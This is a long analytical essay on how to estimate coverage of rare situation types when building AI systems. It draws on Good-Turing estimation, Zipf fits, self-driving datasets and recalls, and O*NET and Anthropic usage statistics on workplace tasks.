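A correct estimate of the uncovered share gives little information about what the share consists of. Suppose 9% of a firm's invoices belong to rare types, all equally common, and there are either ten thousand of these types or ten million. In a log of 1,000 invoices, about 90 would be of rare types, and in both cases nearly every one would be the only invoice of its type. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore be about 9% in both cases, which is correct. But at $200 per task, covering all the rare types would cost $2 million if there were ten thousand and $2 billion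 if there were ten million.

The estimate also can't show whether a particular rare type exists. A situation that occurs once in a million cases is absent from 99.9% of logs of 1,000 cases, so its existence has almost no effect on the count of types seen once. If it can kill someone, the developer has to learn about it another way, perhaps from accident reports or from people who know the work.

*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) points out that a small sample may, by chance, contain no types seen exactly once and so wrongly suggest full coverage. Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. A type that makes up one case in 20,000 is missing from about 61% of logs of 10,000, so an estimate from such a log that nothing remains unseen doesn't rule that type out.

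### Fitting a Zipf exponent

To predict how much additional scenarios will help, the developer needs to know the shape of the tail as well as its present size. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a quick way to estimate the shape. For a power-law tail, the number of types seen once divided by the number of distinct types seen approaches 1/*s*. In the example, 94 ÷ 141 is about two thirds, so *s* is about 1.5. Their formula for doubling a sample then predicts about 83 new types in the next 1,000 invoices.

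The traditional method is to plot frequency against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line, and measure the slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) shows that line-fitting can be badly wrong. The paper tests several methods on 10,000 whole numbers generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Lines fitted to histograms gave 1.5, while the maximum likelihood method, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49. The paper's exponent describes how many items have each count and equals 1 + 1/*s*, for the *s* used here, so the histogram fits turned a true *s* of 0.67 into 2 and made a very heavy tail look light.

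Maximum likelihood also has a problem when the analyst takes the ranks from the log itself. Pilgrim and Hills (2020), in *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators*, explain that the *n*th most frequent type in a log is not necessarily the *n*th most likely type. A few very rare types turn up by luck and rank right behind the common ones, while many equally rare types are missing, so the observed curve drops too steeply at the end. In simulations, the standard estimator overestimated *s* whenever the true value was below about 1.5, and at *s* = 1.1 some bias remained even with a million cases. Piantadosi's remedy of splitting the sample doesn't fully solve the problem, since types absent from both halves still have no rank. Overestimating *s* makes the tail look lighter than it is, so the developer underestimates how much work remains.

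Pilgrim and Hills propose simulating logs for many candidate exponents and keeping the exponents whose logs resemble the real log. This removed most of the bias on artificial data. On books, however, two measures of similarity gave different estimates, and they take this as a sign that drawing words from a simple power law is the wrong model of a text. They analysed *Moby Dick*, which has about 210,000 words, as did Clauset and colleagues. The last column below applies the previous section's formula to each result.

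| Method | Estimated *s* | Types needed to halve the uncovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on counts, common words only (Clauset and colleagues) | 1.053 | about 500,000 times as many |
| Simulation, comparing average logarithms (Pilgrim and Hills) | 1.16 | 76 times as many |
| Maximum likelihood on ranks (Pilgrim and Hills) | 1.19 | 38 times as many |
| Simulation, comparing whole distributions (Pilgrim and Hills) | 1.25 | 16 times as many |

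The estimates of *s* look close, but they imply costs so different that none of them could be used to set a budget, even though the text is long and complete and everyone agrees on what counts as a word.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Many distributions look straight on logarithmic scales over a limited range. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve), and all three plots looked roughly straight. Fitting software will return a power-law exponent for any of these samples. According to *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019), once the analyst has chosen a minimum value, the maximum likelihood fit depends only on the geometric mean of the data, so it can be very bad if the data don't follow a power law.

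Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend a test in which the analyst fits a power law to the data, generates many artificial data sets from it, and measures how much each one differs from its own best fit. If no more than a tenth of them differ by as much as the real data do, the analyst rejects the power law. Otherwise the power law remains plausible, and the analyst compares it with other distributions. The test needs plenty of data, since samples of 100 passed whichever of the three distributions they came from.

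"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, and seven failed. Of the 17 that passed, the evidence for a power law was convincing only for the word counts from *Moby Dick*. For the rest, some other distribution was also plausible or fitted better. Sightings of 591 bird species, which resemble a log of situation types, were compatible with a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential.

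Which of these is right may not matter for describing the log itself, but it matters for predicting beyond it. Clauset and colleagues warn that conclusions there "can differ enormously even if the forms are indistinguishable" within the data. Predicting how much coverage the next hundred thousand scenarios will add requires this kind of extrapolation. A Good-Turing estimate of the share uncovered today is much more reliable than a forecast of how many more scenarios it will take to halve that share.

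### The same cases, cut in two ways

Every method so far requires someone to decide what counts as a type. Studies of business processes often use the trace variant, a distinct sequence of steps that one or more cases follow. In *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining*, van der Aalst describes a log of 14,992 cases, each with a different sequence. Every variant occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the uncovered share is 100%. After he removes the rare steps from every case, only 20 variants remain, and the top four cover 80% of cases. The rarest variant now occurs twice, so the estimate falls to 0%.

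The counts fall by a third from one variant to the next, from 4,999 down to 2, and van der Aalst doesn't say which organisation they come from, so the example is probably constructed, but the effect is real. In his smaller example, 100 cases follow just two sequences, 70 one and 30 the other. Inserting random extra steps until every case is unique gives the log 100 variants, although most of the work is the same as before.

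The filter may remove noise or substance, depending on the steps. A clerk who opened a file twice has probably not created a new situation, but one who stopped a payment to check for fraud has, and a filter based on frequency would remove that step because it is rare. Van der Aalst wants to find routine work that software can take over, so it makes sense to set exceptions aside for that purpose. But he also advises analysts to "make sure that the resulting distribution follows a power law". Analysts who follow this advice can't then cite the power law as a discovery about the work, because they kept adjusting the types until it appeared.

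### Shares of classes and shares of cases

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of sorting the same driving data into finer situation types. Schallau and colleagues recorded 100 five-minute runs in the CARLA driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles in each. They analysed every run once from the viewpoint of each vehicle and cut the recordings at junctions and road sections, which produced 113,767 segments. Logical rules then checked each segment for features such as a left turn, a stop sign or a crossing pedestrian. A tree of features excludes some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a road with one lane. Each remaining combination is a scenario class, or situation type. They could classify the same segments in six ways by leaving out parts of the tree.

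| Features that define the classes | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Crossing pedestrians, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs, plus other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With the features in the fifth row, the segments fell into 175 classes, 15 of which contained 85,120 segments, or 75% of the total. With all features, 3,702 classes never occurred.

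The 26% in the last row is a share of classes, in which a class that occurs ten thousand times counts the same as one that never occurs, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of driving remains uncovered. If the 3,702 missing classes are 74% of the list, the segments contained about 1,300 classes. Even if nearly all of these occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the uncovered share of segments would be at most 1,300 ÷ 113,767, or about 1.1%. Some of the missing classes may also be impossible on the three maps used. For instance, the only junction with a yield sign was on a quiet side road, so a yield sign never coincided with heavy traffic.

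The figure of 1.1% is itself too optimistic as a limit, because the segments are far from independent. Each run had one map, one time of day and one kind of weather, so a hundred cars in the same rainstorm are closer to one observation of rain than to a hundred. A fairer estimate would leave out a whole run at a time and count the segments whose class occurs in no other run. It would still apply only to simulated traffic. (Real driving data come in the next section.)

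### Which cut is the right one?

Dividing types more finely can only raise the Good-Turing estimate. The estimate falls to zero if the types are broad enough and reaches 100% if they include every detail, because each case is then unique. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* makes the choice of types explicit with a function that assigns every observation to a "species". But the function can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone, because the right choice depends on what the types are for.

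The purpose of sorting cases into types here is to decide what to build, which suggests treating two cases as the same type if training on one is enough for the system to handle the other. A developer can test this by training one copy of the system on the first case and another on the second, then comparing them on new cases of the second kind. Invoices that exceed the order by 2% and by 3% would presumably count as the same type, but the two versions of the calendar tasks in the first section, one with an identifier and one in ordinary language, might not.

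The test doesn't always sort situations into distinct types. Training on a hard case may be enough for an easy one but not the reverse. Training at noon may be enough for late afternoon, and late afternoon for dusk, while noon is not enough for night. The developer must also decide what success rate counts as "enough". The number of types also depends on the system, since a better learner has fewer to cover in the same deployment.

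Testing every pair would be impractical, since 1,300 classes make about 845,000 pairs, but the Good-Turing estimate depends only on the types seen once, and the developer can test those directly. In the invoice example, the developer would set aside the 94 invoices that are the only ones of their type, train the agent on the other 906, and test it on the 94. This is a slightly harsher test than leaving out one invoice at a time. If the agent handles 70 of the 94 correctly, the share of future invoices that it is unprepared for is closer to 2.4% than to 9.4%.

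## What do driving data say about rare situations?

Developers of self-driving cars have to collect their data by driving, and the situations that matter most may come up only once in millions of miles. Published driving data now give a fair idea of how much unusual driving there is. They give a much poorer idea of how many kinds of unusual driving there are, and the coverage formulas require that number.

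### A billion test miles

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, estimates how far a car would have to be driven to confirm a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. The test has to cover three to ten times the distance between mishaps, so he settles on a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. At that pace, the other 900 million would take more than eight years.

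Koopman then supposes that the car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and compares two ways this could happen. In the first, there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would show each type about ten times, and with luck the developer would fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles would then show only about 1% of the types, and fixing all of those would improve the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. The title of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* refers to this limit on improvement.

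Both cases assume that all types of surprise are equally rare (a Zipf exponent of 0), so their results differ only because of the number of types. Real surprises probably differ in frequency, which changes the result a lot. The last column below uses the same 100,000 types and overall rate, but with frequencies that follow Zipf's law with *s* = 1.

| After a billion test miles | 100 types, equally rare | 100,000 types, equally rare | 100,000 types, *s* = 1 |
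|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Distinct types among them | 100 | about 995 | about 620 |
| Types met exactly once | almost none | about 990 | about 540 |
| Miles per surprise once the developer has fixed those types | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million | 1.85 million |

The developer fixes fewer types with the uneven list but removes nearly half the danger, because the fixed types include the most common ones. Progress then slows, since ten billion miles would stretch the interval to only about 2.9 million. Still, the existence of a hundred thousand types of surprise does not by itself make road testing futile.

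The developer would also learn quite early which column applies, by counting the types of surprise seen exactly once. After 100 million miles and about a hundred surprises, that count would be around 37 in the first case, nearly 100 in the second and 73 in the third. This check uses the Good-Turing estimate again and requires only a tenth of the planned test, provided the engineers can agree on which surprises are of the same type.

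Koopman's arithmetic shows how a heavy tail would affect a test programme, but it is not evidence that real roads have one. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. In his 2026 essay, he still writes only that the distribution "might be so heavy-tail" that catching enough rare events is impractical, though he does expect robotaxis to need remote human assistants for a long time.

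### The size of Waymo's tail

The most direct measurement of unusual driving comes from Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of rare situations found among millions of miles of ordinary driving. The team first wrote criteria for categories such as construction, cyclists and special vehicles. The criteria include uniformed people directing traffic around roadworks, cyclists losing control nearby, animals on the road and emergency vehicles blocking it. The researchers then searched the logs for stretches that fit, using a multimodal language model and rules that could draw on labels Waymo's software had already attached to the recordings, such as the positions and tracks of other vehicles. Human reviewers discarded any results they did not consider long-tail.

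Xu and colleagues measured how selective this was on a recent set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles. The automatic search selected 6,888 miles (0.1%), and the reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,100 miles (0.03% of the total). By this standard, about one mile in 3,100 was long-tail driving. A fleet that covers two million miles a week on similar roads would drive about 650 such miles every week, so the company would regularly encounter situations that an individual driver seldom meets.

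The 0.03% is the total size of a tail that Waymo's team defined, and it doesn't show how that tail divides into types. The percentage would be the same whether those 2,100 miles contained fifty types that each came up many times or several thousand that each came up once. It is therefore not enough to estimate a Zipf exponent or the effort needed to cover the tail.

The dataset's categories can't fill the gap. One of the 11 is for manually selected clips, and another is for everything that fits nowhere else. The debris category includes animals, broken glass, flooded roads and roadside fires. Intersections, debris and pedestrians have the most clips, but those shares depend on how the team wrote its criteria, so a curve fitted to them would reflect the criteria. Xu and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of clips from several datasets on a scale of 0 to 100. The rarest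 tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and WOD-E2E scored well above the other datasets. This supports the claim that the clips are unusual, but the prompt also asked about complexity and risk, and the scores are a model's ratings rather than counts.

Sorting the same clips by manoeuvre almost eliminates the tail. Most show a car moving straight ahead, a category that includes emergency swerves. About 30% show turns, 10.3% lane changes and 1.7% entry to a motorway. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used older dataset. A developer who used manoeuvres as situation types could cover nearly all driving with a handful of scenarios and still have no example of a cyclist falling over.

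The figure of 0.03% also depends on the search and on the reviewers. The reviewers looked only at clips the search had selected, so any unusual driving that fits none of the search's rules is left uncounted in the other 99.9%. Other reviewers might also have kept more of the clips. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset of 20,000 clips from the logs of Motional, another developer of self-driving cars. A model rated each candidate's difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts reviewed the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72% of them. If Waymo's reviewers had kept that proportion, the tail would have been 0.09% of driving instead of 0.03%.

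The two teams' tasks differed slightly. Huang and colleagues counted something unusual only if it changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or yield, so a strange object at the roadside did not qualify. Motional's engineers had also filtered the logs beforehand, which probably raised the share of good candidates and makes it impossible to calculate a share of all driving. Still, a threefold difference from the last step alone suggests treating 0.03% as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

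### The curse of rarity

The total size of the tail also matters because of how neural networks learn. Liu and Feng complain that people discuss the "long-tail challenge" without clearly defining it, and they offer their own analysis, which they call the "curse of rarity".

A network learns from a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its settings so that it does better. The training program estimates the gradient by averaging over many cases, each of which pushes the settings a little one way or another. Liu and Feng divide the cases into normal driving and safety-critical events, and write ρ for the share that is critical. They assume that the pushes from normal cases cancel out on average, so that only critical cases carry information about safety. Individual normal cases still push in random directions, though, and this adds noise. If the pushes are about as large in normal cases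 as in critical ones, then for the same number of recorded cases

noise from using all cases ≥ (1/ρ) × noise from using the critical cases alone,

where "noise" means the variance of the estimated gradient. Averaging over more cases reduces the variance in proportion to their number. With one critical event in a million cases, training on everything would therefore take at least a million times as many cases to reach the same precision.

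The factor depends on the assumption about the size of the pushes. Liu and Feng defend that assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's settings are random. Once a network drives well on an empty road, empty roads should give it only small pushes, which add less noise. Normal cases would then be useless rather than harmful. Useful cases would be just as rare as before, so the developer would still have to record a great deal of driving to collect them.

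The inequality contains ρ but not the number of types. Koopman's two cases have the same ρ, so the curse is equally severe in both, even though a billion test miles practically solves the first and makes little progress on the second. The curse would arise even if there were only one critical type, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and every engineer knew about it. Coverage as defined in the invoice table would be complete, but the network might still fail to learn.

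The two problems also call for different work. When a known event is rare, the first remedy Liu and Feng propose is to pick out the recordings that contain it and train on those. They add that crashes alone are not enough, since the network also has to learn from near misses, and that much of a crash recording may come from before anything went wrong. Developers can't do this for a type of event that nobody has recorded or thought of. Liu and Feng treat the abundance of possible situations separately, as the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the data required grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a scene. At ten values per variable, two variables give a hundred combinations and six give a million. Liu and Feng think driving suffers from both rarity and high dimensionality, and that each interferes with the usual remedies for the other.

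Most figures people quote about rare driving events concern ρ. Liu and Feng put fatal crashes at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers, and cite Californian reports from 2021 in which test cars handed control back to a person about once per 50,000 miles. Like Waymo's 0.03%, both figures are totals and do not measure the number of types.

### Do new situation types run out?

To find that number, one would sort recorded driving into types and plot the number of distinct types seen against miles driven. If the curve flattened, the list would be nearly complete. For a Zipf tail with *s* above 1, the shape of the curve would also give the exponent.

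Such a curve for real roads is hard to find in published work. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, note that researchers have written a good deal about how well tests cover driving but little about how well recorded data cover it. They mention an earlier proposal to count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a recording, which comes close to the required count. They object that nobody knows the total number of sequences, so one can't calculate a percentage. Without that total, one can't measure the share of types covered, but anyone with the recordings could still calculate the Good-Turing estimate of the share of cases covered.

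*How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) studies a single behaviour, following the car in front, as recorded by 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Such a study can help researchers decide when they have enough examples of one type of situation, but it can't show how many other types there are.

De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage in a different sense, as the share of driving time that fits at least one scenario category. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the self-driving car and looked for ten categories of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in. They found over 200,000 scenarios, and at least one category applied about 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was near or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one more category, "ego vehicle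 has no leading vehicle", would raise coverage to 100%. Every moment would then have a label, which is useful for finding gaps in a catalogue, but an otherwise empty motorway would get the same label whether or not a tyre was lying on it.

The closest thing to a saturation study uses the same recordings. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to group three-second scenes of up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then asked how many scenes a dataset must contain before the list of categories can be called complete. Their method comes from *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* by Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), who accept that a new type of scenario can always turn up and therefore look for a reasonable point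 to stop.

The method adds one imaginary category to the list and gives it a small frequency. A computer then draws scenes at random until every category has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. The reasoning is that a real dataset of that size probably contains every category at least as common as the imaginary one. The first two rows of the table give the results of Hauer and colleagues for artificial lists, and the rows below give those of Roßberg and colleagues for the motorway scenes.

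| Categories | Scenes needed, imaginary category at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (artificial) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 45 (artificial) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers follow from the earlier formula for random draws, by which a category with frequency *p* still has a 5% chance of being absent after about 3/*p* draws. An imaginary category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 scenes, and one at 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000, whatever else is on the list. So the results largely reflect the frequencies the analyst assumed.

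The exceptions are the lists of 128 and 253 categories in the first column, which need about ten times as many scenes as the rule predicts. They evidently include real categories much rarer than 1 in 1,000. The network had 9,841 scenes to learn from, so a category with a single member has a frequency of 1 in 9,841 and requires about 29,500 draws, very close to the 29,986 in the table. The number of scenes required therefore seems to depend on one or two tiny groups that the network happened to form. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of categories made little difference, but Roßberg and colleagues rightly conclude that finer categories generally require more data. Roßberg and colleagues also say they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

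Their results can't show whether new types of scene run out, because the network assigns every scene to the nearest of a fixed number of categories and can never add a new one. The team also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. Taken at face value, the results are not encouraging for anyone who wants a complete list. The 14,058 scenes in the training and test sets together meet only the lowest of the nine requirements for real data, even though motorways are among the simplest places to drive.

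*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a modified power law to how hard vehicles accelerate, brake and move sideways, in recordings of both human and automated driving. The fits are close, with R² typically above 0.95 for the automated vehicles. This is a heavy tail of sizes, like that of Newman's earthquakes. Such data don't distinguish a hard stop for a deer from an equally hard stop for a traffic light. There seems to be no comparable fit for how often different types of situations occur on real roads, so any value of *s* for driving in the cost formulas is a guess.

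### School buses and other common situations

Without data on how often each type of situation occurs, people can easily blame any embarrassing failure on the long tail. Even datasets with "long-tail" in their names include situations that differ in how rare they are. WOD-E2E contains a flock of birds in the road and a falling scooter, which are rare by any standard. Wagner and colleagues spent two years collecting a thousand unusual scenarios, including accidents and road closures but also driving at night and in bad weather. Night driving is rare in many training sets but not on the road.

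A stopped school bus is a better-documented case. School buses run every school morning and afternoon, and American drivers must wait while the red lights flash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past them. In its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do next. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped or slowed for a school bus would sometimes register that it might be in the way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

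On this account, the situation was not rare, and the system had been prepared for it. The car first responded to the bus correctly, but then a second aim overrode that response. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. In the coverage formulas, a type of situation stays covered once the developer has prepared for it, but here an update apparently undid part of the preparation. Koopman's arithmetic also depends on fixed surprises staying fixed.

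No one would have learned any of this from the number of failures per mile. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks of the citations, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. That is close to the rate of surprises in Koopman's example, where each type is so rare that it may not occur in a billion miles. A type's failure rate per mile is its frequency multiplied by the probability of failing when it comes up, so a common situation that the car nearly always gets right can cause as many failures as a very rare one that it always gets wrong. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met, which the recall report doesn't give. Citations also undercount the failures, since the first known incident didn't lead to one.

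Later events make Waymo's account look incomplete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official's email to Waymo (Topka, 2025). Five came after Waymo assured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence, since some of the cars may not yet have had the new software. But by January the district's count was 23, and violations had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, that release can't be the whole explanation.

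In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. A later fix may have worked, although the period includes the summer holidays.

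More training did not obviously help in the meantime. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions, because it may make faulty behavior hard to locate and remove. The recall report, however, describes a conflict between two aims, which could arise in other designs too.

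Koopman would still call the school bus an edge case. He defines edge cases by their under-representation in training, and extends the definition to any mistake that broken equipment doesn't explain. This denies companies the excuse that an incident was rare, but it also groups together problems that need different fixes. Developers need new scenarios to cover a missing type, whereas to catch a skill damaged by an update, they need to keep the old scenarios after the car has learned them and rerun them before each release.

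Even in truly rare situations, a system that fails may have first produced a reasonable plan. Wagner and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they drive. In 50% to 97% of the unusual scenarios, depending on the model, at least one action in the written plan didn't match the path the model then chose. When the two differed, the written plan was usually better. In one example, the plan was to slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of the lane was closed ahead, but the model went straight on without slowing.

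## How are workplace tasks distributed?

Several existing sources record what people do in offices. The US government publishes lists of what people in each occupation do, and the AI company Anthropic publishes counts of what people ask its models to do. The software that firms use for orders and invoices records each step and when it happened. These records were not designed to measure coverage, and each counts something different.

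### O\*NET's list of tasks

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, is the closest thing to a catalogue of all paid work. The current release of its *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each a short description of something people in one occupation do. One task of sheet metal workers, for example, is to maintain equipment and to repair or modify it when necessary.

O\*NET's *Task Ratings* gives scores for the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the scores come from people who do the jobs and from experts on them. For frequency, they choose one of seven answers, which *Task Categories* lists from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". The ratings file has 165,780 rows, or nine for each of 18,420 tasks. The nine rows are presumably the shares of people who chose each of the seven frequency answers,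 plus one score each for importance and relevance.

An analyst could turn these answers into a rough frequency curve for American work. In a year of 250 eight-hour days, an hourly task comes up 2,000 times and a yearly task comes up once. The analyst would then multiply each task's count by the number of people in the occupation, since a task that a million people do once a year happens as often as one that 500 people do every hour. The result would be imprecise, because "More than monthly" covers anything from about 13 to 50 times a year and the two end categories have no outer limit. But it would describe work in general rather than the work people give to AI.

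The curve would still be based on O\*NET's task descriptions, and the number of descriptions depends on editing. An earlier release of O\*NET's task file had 19,281 tasks, 443 more than the current one, but the drop presumably doesn't mean that Americans stopped doing 443 tasks. Each task also belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar duties in two occupations count as two tasks.

For training scenarios, a bigger difficulty is that a single task description can cover many different situations. Repairing equipment includes every machine in the workshop and everything that can go wrong with it. A worker who answers "More than weekly" reports how often something needs repair, but not whether it is usually the same worn blade or a new fault each time. The ten invoice types in the first section would probably fit into one or two O\*NET tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train one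 model, which is more than the number of tasks O\*NET lists for the entire US economy, although most of those coding tasks would presumably fall under a few descriptions of programming.

New kinds of work appear on O\*NET's list only when editors add them. The August 2026 release added or updated "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. A kind of case that comes up twice a year in one office will probably never get its own entry. O\*NET is therefore a reasonable check on whether a developer has forgotten a whole area of work, but 18,838 is far too low a count of situation types.

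### The ten most common tasks given to Claude

Anthropic samples conversations with its Claude models and assigns each one to an O\*NET task. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) counted more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, in November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations, and the most common, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6%. On the API, which businesses and developers use to connect their own software to Claude, the top ten made up 32% of the traffic, and the same task came first with about 10%.

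The top ten tasks' share on Claude.ai rose from 21% in January 2025 to 23% in August and 24% in November. It then fell to 19% in February 2026, as Anthropic (2026) reported in March. On the API, the top ten's share rose from 28% in August 2025 to 32% in November and 33% in February 2026.

Anthropic attributes the fall on Claude.ai to changes in usage that have little to do with how work is distributed. Programmers were moving from the chat product to the API. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break during the week of the sample. Personal use, which includes questions about sport and the weather, rose from 35% to 42%.

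The API figure depends on what counts as one case. Much of the coding that moved to the API came through Claude Code, a coding agent that splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each request as a separate task. An afternoon of programming might be one conversation on Claude.ai but dozens of records on the API, spread over several task categories. Anthropic says this is why concentration on the API stayed roughly flat while coding grew.

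Almost all the tasks in the February sample had already appeared in earlier ones, but this would happen even if people kept asking for new types of work, because the catalogue has a fixed number of entries. By the *K*/*n* bound given earlier, a million conversations sorted into 18,838 tasks leave at most 1.9% of cases uncovered on average, whatever the requests are. As with the motorway scenes, a new kind of request goes under the closest existing description.

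In June 2026, Anthropic also sorted conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. The largest were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Together, these three categories made up 43% of conversations, more than twice the share that ten O\*NET tasks had in February. Most of that difference must come from the categories being broader than the tasks.

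### One share fits many curves

If 18,000 tasks followed Zipf's law with *s* = 1, the ten most common would hold

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/18,000) = 2.93 ÷ 10.38 = 28%.

This is close to the measured shares, which range from 19% to 33%. However, solving for *s* from a measured share gives an exponent that depends on the month, the product and the length of the list, so the match isn't enough to conclude that workplace tasks have an exponent of about 1.

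| Where and when | Share of the top ten | *s* if there are 3,000 tasks | *s* if there are 18,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 24% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| API, November 2025 | 32% | 0.98 | 1.04 |

In the first row, covering 80% of conversations would take about 930 tasks on the shorter list and about 3,100 on the longer one. Both calculations assume that Zipf's law holds for the whole list. Without that assumption, the range is much wider. For example, the first task could have 6% of conversations and another 47 could have 2% each. These 48 tasks add up to 100%, and the top ten hold 24%, as on Claude.ai in November. Thousands of other tasks could still appear occasionally, as long as their combined share was too small to notice. A developer would then need 38 tasks to reach 80%.

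The other nine tasks in the top ten share 18%, or 2% each on average. Compared with the top task's share, that implies a slope of about *s* = 0.7 within the top ten. If frequencies kept falling that slowly, the shares would add up to 100% by roughly the 350th task, or within the first thousand after allowing for rounding. Appel and colleagues saw more than 3,000 tasks, so the curve must fall more steeply further down, as it does for rare words. An exponent measured among the most common tasks therefore doesn't apply to the rare ones.

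It is also easy to find a match by accident. With *s* = 1 and 30 categories, the top three would together hold 46%, close to the 43% that Anthropic found for types of output. But their individual shares would be 25%, 13% and 8%, whereas the measured shares are 17%, 15% and 11%.

The figures do rule out a steep Zipf curve that starts at the first task. At *s* = 1.5, the most common task would account for at least 38% of conversations, but it accounts for 6% or 10%. Describing the tail requires the frequency of every task. Anthropic's public dataset *EconomicIndex* (2025) includes task-level figures, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 came with task-level data for both Claude.ai and the API. Anyone can plot a rank-frequency curve from these files and apply the tests in the third section, though the curve would cover only the tasks people bring to Claude.

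### Whose work the logs record

About 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work in both November and February. Coursework and personal use made up the other 54%, though the mix of the two changed. Anthropic assigns an occupational task to every conversation, so a personal request for help with a short story may count towards a writer's tasks. The top-ten shares therefore include coursework and personal use as well as work.

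The remaining work comes from an unusual group of people. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, roughly 30% of respondents had such jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Food preparation, transport and construction hardly appear. More than 15,000 of O\*NET's tasks did not appear on Claude.ai in November, and many of these are physical, such as making ducts for heating systems.

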